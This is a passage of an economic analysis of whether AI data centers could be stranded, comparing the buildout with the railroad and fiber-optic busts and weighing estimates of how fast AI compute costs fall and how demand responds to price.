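Hull and Sattath model a cryptocurrency that subsidizes computing by paying its miners to do useful calculations instead of Bitcoin's deliberately wasteful ones. In one example, the subsidy is worth a quarter of what customers already spend on such calculations, and demand starts with an elasticity of 3. The price falls by a sixth, and customers use 50 percent more computing. Total electricity use ends up 20 percent higher than before, even counting what the old mining consumed. Something similar could happen when investors pay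 for AI companies to sell below cost. But in the model, a fixed subsidy buys a smaller discount on each unit as use grows.

In Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), a single planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips and better algorithms, to maximize the value of households' consumption over time. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks people do now. The planner buys compute as long as the extra output is worth it, and the model does not assume any price elasticity for compute.

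How much compute is worth buying depends largely on how well one task can substitute for another. *GATE* treats tasks as complements, meaning each is more useful when the others get done too. If AI can do any amount of bookkeeping but people still have to fix the pipes, more bookkeeping adds little, so the planner has less reason to buy compute. Limits on data, which the model leaves out, might reduce demand for compute further.

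*GATE* is less useful for judging whether companies are building too much now. It sets the share of tasks that AI already does at the level that makes today's spending on compute optimal, so it assumes that companies are not overspending at the start. In the standard version, the planner also foresees how fast algorithms will improve, which no real company can do.

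## The case that owners would lose money while the machines kept running

The people who paid for a data center can lose their money even when it is full. If a glut of computing pushes rents down far enough, the owners can't repay their lenders, and new owners buy the equipment for much less than it cost and keep the chips running. People who expect this to happen cite American railroads and the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s as precedents.

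### When an owner switches a chip off

Turning off a chip saves its owner only the cost of electricity, upkeep and sometimes building space. It doesn't recover the purchase price. So it pays to keep the chip running as long as the income from renting it out covers those costs, however little that leaves toward the purchase price. Economists call this the shut-down rule.

The cost of running Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, shows how low rents could go. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) puts the cost of hosting a server with eight H100s at $1,871 a month, or $0.32 an hour per chip. Buying and financing the server costs $7,025 a month, or $1.20 an hour per chip. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) also arrives at $0.32. A 700-watt chip, plus 30 percent for cooling and other losses, uses 7 cents of electricity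 an hour at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, and operations add 25 cents.

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The table uses Patel and Nishball's costs and assumes that customers rent the chip every hour of the year.

| Rent per hour | Owner's yearly result if the chip runs | If it is off |
|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | Gains $7,200 | Loses $10,500 |
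| $1.52 | Breaks even | Loses $10,500 |
| $1.00 | Loses $4,600 | Loses $10,500 |
| $0.32 | Loses $10,500 | Loses $10,500 |
| $0.20 | Loses $11,600 | Loses $10,500 |

The owner starts losing money once rent has fallen 35 percent, but switches the chip off only after a fall of 86 percent.

Some owners would shut down sooner because they also rent data center space. The property company CBRE reported a record asking rent of $196.25 a month per kilowatt in late 2025. An eight-chip H100 server needs about 10 kilowatts, so the space costs $0.34 per chip-hour. Adding electricity for the whole server and Matsuoka's figure for operations raises the shutdown threshold to about $0.72, which chip rental prices would reach if they fell about 70 percent. But an owner with a long lease owes the rent whether or not the machines run, so it wouldn't affect the decision to shut down. Expensive power matters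 less than rent. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts electricity from on-site gas plants at $0.14–0.21 per kilowatt-hour, which would add only 5 to 12 cents per chip-hour.

Debt doesn't affect whether a chip is worth running. If the owner goes bankrupt, the new owner faces the same running costs. A buyer who pays $5,000 for a used H100 and runs it for four years would break even, before interest, at a rent of $0.46 an hour. The buyer would make $4,700 a year at $1.00 an hour, the rent at which the first owner was losing $4,600 a year.

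Competition from newer chips is the most likely way for rents to fall below the threshold. Matsuoka measures the cost of running a model by the data a chip moves from its memory, and puts running costs at 5.4 cents per petabyte on an H100 and 2.2 cents on a B200, a later Nvidia chip. If a glut pushed prices down to the B200's running cost, an H100 doing the same work would earn about $0.13 an hour, less than it costs to run, and its owner would turn it off. In a milder glut, the newest buyers suffer most. Someone who bought a still newer GB300 system in 2026 needs a price 3.2 times the H100's running cost to break even, so owners who have already paid off their H100s can charge less than that and still make money. Where power is scarce, though, an owner may retire a working chip early to make room for a better one.

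Old chips can still be useful. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 used V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2018, and ran language models on them for a year. The price of a V100 had fallen from $10,000 at launch to $60 by March 2026. At that point, building the same cluster would have cost $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s. But the old chips used so much more electricity per token that they were cheaper overall only where power was cheap.

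### Railroads

American railroads laid about 33,000 miles of track in the few years before 1873, much of it with borrowed money. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts that when investors stopped buying their bonds, many of the companies went bankrupt and caused one of New York's biggest banks to fail, and the panic of 1873 followed. A second railroad boom ended in the depression of 1893, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*.

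The track remained after the railroads failed. Alhambra Partners' *Weekly Market Pulse*, written by an investment adviser, estimates that railroads accounted for about 20 percent of all US capital formation. It says they transformed the economy, "just not fast enough to save the early investors". This precedent supports the idea that investors can lose money on something useful. It is less relevant to efficiency, because the railroads failed from too much track and debt, not because better engines reduced the need for track.

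### Fiber

The fiber crash is a much closer match. In the five years after Congress opened up the telecom market in 1996, companies spent more than $500 billion on fiber, switches and wireless networks. By the end of 2002, customers were using at most 2 percent of North America's long-distance capacity, according to *The Telecommunications Crash* (Litan 2002).

Forecasters had badly overestimated demand. Internet traffic doubled about once a year, not every three months as was popularly claimed. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, also showed that the internet took up only 10 percent of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks at the end of 1997. Private data lines took up 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, while voice calls took up the other 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent. At these three growth rates, total traffic would rise fourfold in four years, which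 is about what happened.

Over the same four years, companies increased their miles of fiber fivefold, and better equipment allowed each strand to carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Without the better equipment, the fivefold increase in fiber would have only slightly exceeded the fourfold increase in traffic, so efficiency caused most of the glut. White, an economist at New York University, gave a similar explanation in 2003. The telecom companies had some protection that AI companies lack, because a strand could carry more only after they bought new equipment, whereas a better algorithm often runs on chips already in place.

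A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?* reported that the price of moving data between New York and London fell sixfold in 2001 alone. Litan explains that sending another signal cost almost nothing, so competition drove prices below what the companies needed to pay their debts, which is an example of the shut-down rule.

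Starr (2002), in *The Great Telecom Implosion*, counted 23 bankrupt telecom companies. Tunguz (2025), in *Circular Financing*, counts 47 failures between 2000 and 2003 among the new local carriers alone. Shareholders lost about $2 trillion and half a million people lost their jobs, but the networks kept working. The bankrupt carrier 360networks told Light Reading that it had dropped some unused routes but had not switched off any that carried traffic.

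The buyers got bargains. Global Crossing's network, which cost $15 billion to build, went on sale for $1.4 billion, according to Palazzo's *"Monster" Telecom Network Draining Oceans of Capital*. Level 3, a carrier that survived, bought assets from its failed competitors, and CenturyLink paid $34 billion for Level 3 in 2017, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. In 2002, 15 years before that sale, Level 3 had itself warned that it might break the terms of a bank loan.

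Companies laid little new fiber for most of the following decade, and *Communications of the ACM* later reported that much of the old fiber still carried no traffic. In 2002, Litan noted that video on demand, one of the services expected to fill the networks, had yet to arrive. It later did, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) says the boom's fiber became part of the later internet economy's infrastructure. The paper also warns against assuming that everything a boom leaves behind will be worth having.

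### How the AI buildout compares in size

The AI buildout may become larger relative to the economy than either precedent. The historical figures below come from the March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper.

| Buildout | Years | Average yearly investment as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, March 2026 draft | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |
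| AI, later estimate | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

Van Nieuwerburgh's later figures for railroads and telecom differ somewhat from these, so both sets are rough. The AI figures are mostly forecasts. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that US spending on data centers and factories for IT equipment had reached only 0.8 percent of GDP by mid-2026. That is about the average for the fiber boom.

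A bust on this scale would hurt people who never invested in a data center. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which found that the canal, railroad and internet booms all ended in investment reversals that caused recessions. Cheap equipment is less useful to a business that can't borrow or has lost its customers.

### Chips cannot wait

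The main objection to the fiber comparison is that fiber lasts for decades and AI chips do not. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the two booms, finds that short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost in the AI boom. An H100 stored for ten years would probably be scrap, while fiber can still carry data after ten years of disuse.

Suppose demand takes five years to catch up with supply, and each layer of the $8.2 billion, 200-megawatt campus loses value evenly over its expected life. The $5.6 billion of chips and servers would be worth nothing. The building would still be worth about $1.65 billion and the power connection $0.3 billion, which together make up 24 percent of the original investment. Customers would have had cheap computing in the meantime, but hardly any of the chips would be left for businesses in the 2030s.

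### Would the buildings and power be worth inheriting?

The usual reply is that the long-lived assets are the scarce ones. SynMax's *Placing the Bust* points out that a grid connection takes three to seven years to get, while a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months. SynMax, which sells satellite data on construction sites, expects a glut to reduce the value of chips and hurt the companies that borrowed to buy them, while land with a power connection keeps its value.

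The current market supports this. Tenants had leased more than 80 percent of the space under construction in the main North American markets by mid-2026, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), and what remained would last less than six months. Old Bitcoin mines are a small precedent, because their grid connections are useful for AI even though their mining chips are not. Philpot, in *Neocloud Unit Economics*, estimates that the facility costs about $5,000 per H100 in a converted mine and $14,000 on a new site, and that conversion takes months, compared with 18 to 30 months for a new site. Philpot works for Luxor, a company that does business with miners, but CoreWeave and others have signed multibillion-dollar deals for converted mines.

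But fiber was the long-lasting part of what the telecom boom built, and its price still fell by more than 80 percent. Its durability kept it useful but didn't protect the people who had paid for it. Canals lasted too, and railroads made them redundant, according to EconoFact.

SynMax concedes that its argument holds only if manufacturers make chips faster than the grid can power them. If better algorithms caused the glut, power connections would no longer be scarce either. Leased buildings would probably empty first. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that hyperscalers short of work might move it into the data centers they own. Many planned sites may never be built, which would limit the damage. SynMax found that, as of August 2026, land had not been cleared for 39 percent of the US capacity due to open in 2027.

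The fiber comparison holds best for prices. In both cases, running costs are low enough that competition can wipe out the owners' investment without stopping the service. Running costs are higher for AI, where hosting makes up about a fifth of an H100's total cost, so old chips do eventually get switched off. The comparison fails after a bust, because AI would leave behind powered buildings that someone would have to buy new chips for.

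An AI glut may also produce fewer bargains than the fiber glut did. Fiber became cheap because its owners were desperate to sell. Tunguz notes that the telecom supplier Lucent sold to heavily indebted startups, whereas Nvidia's four largest customers made $451 billion in operating cash flow in 2024. Hyperscalers have since started borrowing more, but most could still write down their chips and go on using them. Forced sales would come mainly from neoclouds, so a glut could cost investors a great deal while putting only a small part of the equipment on the market at fire-sale prices.

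## How fast AI is becoming cheaper

Efficiency gains can leave a data center idle only if the compute needed for each task falls faster than the builder planned for. Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from less than twofold a year to about 60-fold. The data are poor, but the larger problem is that researchers measure different things. Some track the price of an answer, while others track the compute needed to train or run a model. Most estimates also combine the effects of better software with those of better chips and price wars.

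### Why an answer gets cheaper

New chips are the easiest cause to measure. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year is based on how much computing power the average dollar of AI chip spending bought each quarter, after inflation.

Faster serving software, which runs finished models, gets more answers out of the same chip. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than writing them one by one. This adds operations, because the large model throws away the wrong guesses, but the chip finishes sooner. Data center owners rent out chips by the hour, so the time saved affects them, not the number of operations. A language model also normally compares each new token with every earlier one. Sparse attention limits the comparison to a selection of earlier tokens, which saves the most computation on long documents.

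Gains from tuning have a ceiling, according to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, because no chip can be more than 100 percent busy and engineers can't round a model's numbers to less than one bit. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that tuning might make a hastily written system 20 times as efficient, and perhaps triple the efficiency of one that engineers have already worked on for many months.

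Smaller models probably save more. According to *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, the cost of running a model depends mainly on its active parameters, the learned numbers a chip must fetch and multiply for each token. Distillation gives a small model much of a large one's ability by training it on the large one's output. A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token, so it can store a lot of knowledge and still run cheaply. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the compute needed to run models. If so, continued savings depend on someone training better large models to copy, which takes a great deal of compute.

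Models can also write less. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Sonnet 4 reason much more concisely than Sonnet 3.7. In the FrontierMath comparison, the later OpenAI model needed 5 million tokens instead of 43 million, almost a ninefold drop. But the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, according to Epoch AI. That is a rate of about fivefold a year. Each token must have cost nearly three times as much, so the drop in tokens greatly overstates the saving.

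Finally, sellers cut prices to keep customers. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points to a chart that OpenAI published when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. On that chart, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro at its old price. Sellers can cut prices below the cost of serving a model only as long as investors cover the losses, whereas researchers can go on finding better methods.

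### Splitting the price fall into its parts

The most careful attempt to separate these causes is *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), from MIT. It uses archived web pages to find the token price from each model's cheapest provider between April 2024 and November 2025. It then multiplies that price by the number of tokens the model needed to complete a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI's records. This gives the cost of the whole test, so a model with a low price per token but very long answers doesn't look cheap.

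The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a set of competition mathematics problems known as AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. For each one, the team fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). It stretches the scale near 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a model of the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a customer watching costs would choose among those.

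The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold a year on the mathematics, which the researchers round to 5 to 10 times. To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so no host can charge much more than it costs to run them. They then divided by the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30 percent a year, to estimate algorithmic progress.

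| Source of the yearly fall in price | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition between sellers | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The two figures for algorithms are close, but each has a wide margin of error, from roughly 1.5-fold to between 7- and 8-fold. They also depend on looking only at the best-value models. When the team included every open-weight model with a science score, the price after adjusting for hardware did not fall at all. The team attributes this to developers building many models for speed or other skills rather than for the lowest cost on a science test. That is reasonable, but it means that customers who don't keep switching to the best-value model will see their prices fall less than threefold a year.

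The rate also depends on how good the answers have to be. The price of reaching a given science score fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, barely more than cheaper hardware alone would explain. Work that an AI could already do cheaply in 2024 has therefore not become much cheaper since.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. At a constant test cost, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. A customer who always moves to the newest model may therefore need more compute every year.

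### Thirteenfold or less than twofold

Of two estimates from the second half of 2026, one is higher than MIT's and one is lower. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The yearly drop was 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. According to the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the cost has fallen at this pace since 2023.

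In the first months after a model reaches a new score, the price of achieving that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up.

The main example shows how much of the fall in cost can come from pricing decisions. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. Just under 18 months later, Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. The timing fits OpenAI's July 30 price cut better than Luna's announcement on June 26, so the calculation probably uses the reduced price. If so, the cut alone accounts for a fivefold drop, most of which did not come from cheaper serving.

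*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, combined 21,024 list prices with a measure of model ability based on benchmark scores, then estimated how the price per token changed for a model of constant ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold. Other ways of handling errors in the scores give annual falls of between 1.4- and 2.4-fold. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini came on sale. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026.

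The two studies differ mostly in what they count. Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks the prices of all models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. Zhu also uses published prices per token, which miss discounts and any savings from shorter answers. When Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task, the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, too few to show a decline or to test the 13-fold figure.

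Zhu's data also end just as prices began to fall again. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token price indexes fell sharply in the months before October 2026. Algorithms are unlikely to have stopped improving for six months and then improved suddenly. Prices seem to move when companies launch models or undercut each other, so a few months of price data are weak evidence about compute.

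Epoch AI's figure is much closer to MIT's after a rough adjustment for chips and competition. Dividing Epoch AI's 13-fold a year by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from chips leaves about 9. Dividing again by MIT's estimates of the effect of competition, 1.2 and 2.5, leaves between 3.5 and 7.6. The slower rate for older abilities, 4.7-fold a year, points to the lower end, because their early price premium has probably gone. Without the gain from chips, that rate is 3.2-fold, almost the same as MIT's result.

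### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The estimate is widely quoted, but Byrnes disputes it. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a trend line to them. The compute needed fell nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average across all the levels, and 16-fold a year at the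 median. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

One objection was that a few wasteful models drive the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute for what they could do, which makes later models look like bigger advances than they were. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the index levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. But leaving out both wasteful models lowers the average only from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stays at 16-fold, so the objection explains only a small part of the high estimate.

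A more serious weakness is that the results for single levels range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to which models are in the data. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can train on a stronger model's output. And a model that takes less compute to train can cost more to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer.

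Byrnes noticed that three well-known estimates all imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months: Epoch AI's halving time, a guess of a fourfold improvement a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and MIT's estimate of threefold a year. Byrnes thinks this agreement is a coincidence, because MIT's figure is about running models and the other two are about training them.

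The objection to Epoch AI's figure is that some improvements matter more as models get bigger. The transformer replaced an older design around 2018. Suppose its advantage over that design was ten times as large at 2025 sizes as at 2018 sizes. Even if researchers had changed only the size of their models in those seven years, Epoch AI's method would record a tenfold gain, or 39 percent a year. Amodei's guess of fourfold a year would amount to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable, though Amodei may have meant only the recent pace. Byrnes suspects that the guess also includes engineers' work to keep ever larger groups of chips busy, which others already count as growth in hardware.

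As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better training data 8, better learning methods 5 and software tuning 2.5. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes admits to never having trained a language model, but the total does not depend on the split, and it is much closer to Epoch AI's figure than to Scher's.

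Training efficiency is the less useful measure for data center owners. Compute in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so developers have not used the savings to rent fewer chips.

### Benchmarks flatter small models

Nearly all of these estimates assume that two models with the same benchmark score are equally useful, which probably makes progress look faster than it is. Test questions leak into training data, and developers know which tests people will look at. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks but be more brittle than larger models. A company that switches to a small model because of its score may find that the model fails on unusual cases, and switch back.

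In one test in Zhu's audit, six of the nine benchmarks showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price by at least 45 percent under two of Zhu's three ways of handling errors. People can mostly ignore this problem when they use benchmarks to pick the better of two models, but not when they use them to measure the pace of progress.

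The evidence is thinnest for software work, which matters a lot because coding agents can run for hours. MIT estimated a 4.7-fold yearly fall in price for SWE-bench Verified, but the estimate rests on 13 data points, and its margin of error runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* estimates that the cost of reaching a score on Aider Polyglot, a coding test, halves every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, depending on which standard method is used to fit a line to the same data. These correspond to yearly falls in cost of about 31-, 365- and 3,200-fold.

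A November 2026 Epoch AI *Data Insight* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from new chips that suit agents better, so the gain from software could be smaller than 1.8-fold.

### Whether AI-led research is speeding up the gains

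Past trends would be a poor guide if AI systems began to find efficiency improvements faster than people do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research group GovAI, combines four estimates of efficiency progress, giving most weight to the falling compute needed to run models. The combined estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli compares this with the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, and estimates that each doubling of total research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

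That ratio matters because AI systems are starting to do the research. If doubling the research effort makes AI more than twice as efficient, the same chips can run more than twice as many automated researchers, which is enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If efficiency less than doubles, each round of progress is weaker than the last. The estimate of 2.1 is so close to the threshold of two that Tadepalli calls it a knife-edge. Progress sustains itself in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The model assumes that a shortage of chips for experiments never holds the research back.

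The ratio also gives a rough idea of how much the pace could change. If research effort grew twice as fast because AI did more of the work, efficiency would improve about 6-fold a year. If effort grew half as fast because hiring slowed and AI did not make up for it, efficiency would improve about 1.6-fold a year.

So far there is more evidence that AI speeds up programming than that it speeds up efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Nobody has shown that the extra code made models cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye think their 13-fold pace goes back to about 2021, when AI did almost none of the research. Epoch AI also warns that millions of automated researchers might be hard to coordinate.

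### The rate that matters for stranding

A chip owner needs to know how much less chip time a task takes each year because of better methods, at a quality customers will accept. Some published figures measure this more closely than others.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Compute to train a model that matches an earlier one |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | Lowest price of a given score, including chips and competition |
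| Gundlach and colleagues, total | 5- to 10-fold | Price of a given score among the best-value models |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms | About 3-fold | The same, without chips and competition |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | Compute for a given task, from four pooled estimates |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | List price of a token at constant ability, for all models on sale |

The most defensible estimate is that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls about threefold a year, though anything from twofold to sevenfold is plausible. The upper end reflects Epoch AI's data after removing the effects of chips and competition on prices. The lower end allows for inflated benchmark scores and customers who are slow to switch models. A rate of 13-fold or more is a good guide to how fast the price of a given ability falls, and therefore to the revenue of companies that sell AI, but it greatly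 overstates how quickly chips become unnecessary.

Even the narrower range leaves builders with a lot of uncertainty, because the gains compound while a site is under construction. If a company plans for algorithms to improve threefold a year and they improve fivefold, then after two years of building, the tasks it expected to fill the site would fill only 36 percent of it. Installed compute is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the number of tasks of a given difficulty has to rise 7.5-fold every year to keep the chips as busy as they are now.

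## Whether demand is keeping up with efficiency and new supply

Chip owners need the number of tasks to grow 7.5-fold each year, and lower prices should produce part of that growth. Economists have begun to measure how strongly customers respond to price, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of AI models through one account.

### How buyers respond to price

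The most careful estimate of how price affects use comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies open-weight models, which several companies host at different prices. Customers get the same model from each host, so differences in use are more likely to reflect price. A comparison of expensive and cheap models would not isolate the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more customers.

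They collected 32,539 daily records of the tokens each host served for each model, and fitted the equation

log(tokens) = β₁ × log(price) + β₂ × log(speed) + β₃ × log(delay) + β₄ × log(context length) + fixed effects + error

Speed is the number of tokens per second, delay is the wait for the first token, and context length is the longest prompt the host accepts. Fixed effects are separate constants for each date, model or host, which account for differences the other terms miss. The coefficient β₁ is the price elasticity with a minus sign.

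| What the fixed effects account for | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 |
| Date and model | 1.08 |
| Each model on each date, and each host's usual popularity for that model | 1.11 |

The first figure is too low because it still mixes good models with bad ones. The economists prefer the last figure, which is just above 1, the threshold for the Jevons paradox. But it includes customers switching between hosts, so it doesn't measure how the whole market responds to price. Suppose ten hosts each serve 100 million tokens a day and one cuts its price by 10 percent. It gains 11 million tokens, 8 million from the other hosts and 3 million from new work, so the elasticity for that host is about 1.1. If all ten cut their prices together, each gains only the 3 million tokens of new work, and the market's elasticity is about 0.3.

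The economists did not measure how much of the response was new work, but they conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Over several years the response could be larger, because companies take time to decide how to use AI.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a model priced 10 percent lower was used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more, an elasticity below 0.1. That figure comes from comparing different models, so it has the same flaw as the 0.55 estimate. It is better evidence that customers will pay more for a model they trust than of what happens when every price falls.

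### OpenAI's summer discount

A discount in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, developers on OpenRouter could buy two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, at half price. OpenAI also cut their list prices on July 30, bringing the total reduction to 60 percent for Terra and 90 percent for Luna. The largest model, Sol, stayed at full price and served as a comparison.

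Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna and 1.1-fold for Sol, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. These increases imply elasticities of roughly 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, after allowing for Sol's growth.

Those elasticities are again for single products. The two models' share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' shares. Shares alone can't show how much of the extra use was new, because most rivals' token counts were also rising.

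The days after the sale are more informative. Daily use of the two models averaged 38% more after the half-price offer ended than during it. The models had launched only on July 9, and developers were still adopting them. Other causes of growth seem to have outweighed the doubling of the price, but six days of data are weak evidence.

### The November figures

Paid token use rose 79 percent from October to November 2026, while the average price fell 39 percent and spending rose 8 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Changes this large call for logarithms:

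ln(1.79) ÷ −ln(0.61) = 0.58 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1.2

The article does not name its source, but its figures probably come from OpenRouter, because two days later EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) presented OpenRouter's data as an extension of them. The second article gives OpenRouter's own elasticity measure as 1.2 for the fourth quarter through November 16. It also reports that paid use rose 39 percent between the two latest four-week periods while spending stayed flat, a ratio of 1.0, so the rebound disappears when the dates change.

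OpenRouter's measure of how use responds to price was 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.6 in the third. Neither number is a true elasticity, because use was also growing for other reasons. An elasticity of 5.5 would mean that a 10 percent price cut raises use by almost 80 percent. It is much more likely that developers were rapidly adopting AI while prices happened to slip.

If the true elasticity is exactly 1, price cuts leave spending unchanged, so any growth in spending must have another cause. Spending grew 8 percent in November. If use would have grown by more than 8 percent at unchanged prices, the true elasticity was below 1. Use could easily have grown that fast, since paid use on the platform grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November. If use would have grown by 20 percent at unchanged prices, the elasticity was about 0.8.

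The average price also fell, although most list prices did not change. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded the list prices of 374 paid models every day and found that 83 percent never changed. The rest had 129 price cuts and 123 increases. The average must have fallen largely because customers sent more of their tokens to cheap models.

Suppose a developer sends 100 million tokens a month to a model that costs $1 per million. The next month, the developer moves half the work to a model that costs $0.20 per million but uses three times as many tokens for the same work. Token use doubles to 200 million, the bill falls from $100 to $80, and the average price drops 60 percent. The formula gives an elasticity of about 0.8, although neither model's price has changed and the developer has done no extra work.

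In OpenRouter's data, growth in spending had reached zero, but the elasticity measure was still slightly above 1. Kedrosky concluded from the same data that elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". An elasticity near zero would mean that customers ignored price cuts, but that month they moved a lot of work to cheaper models.

### Tokens and revenue

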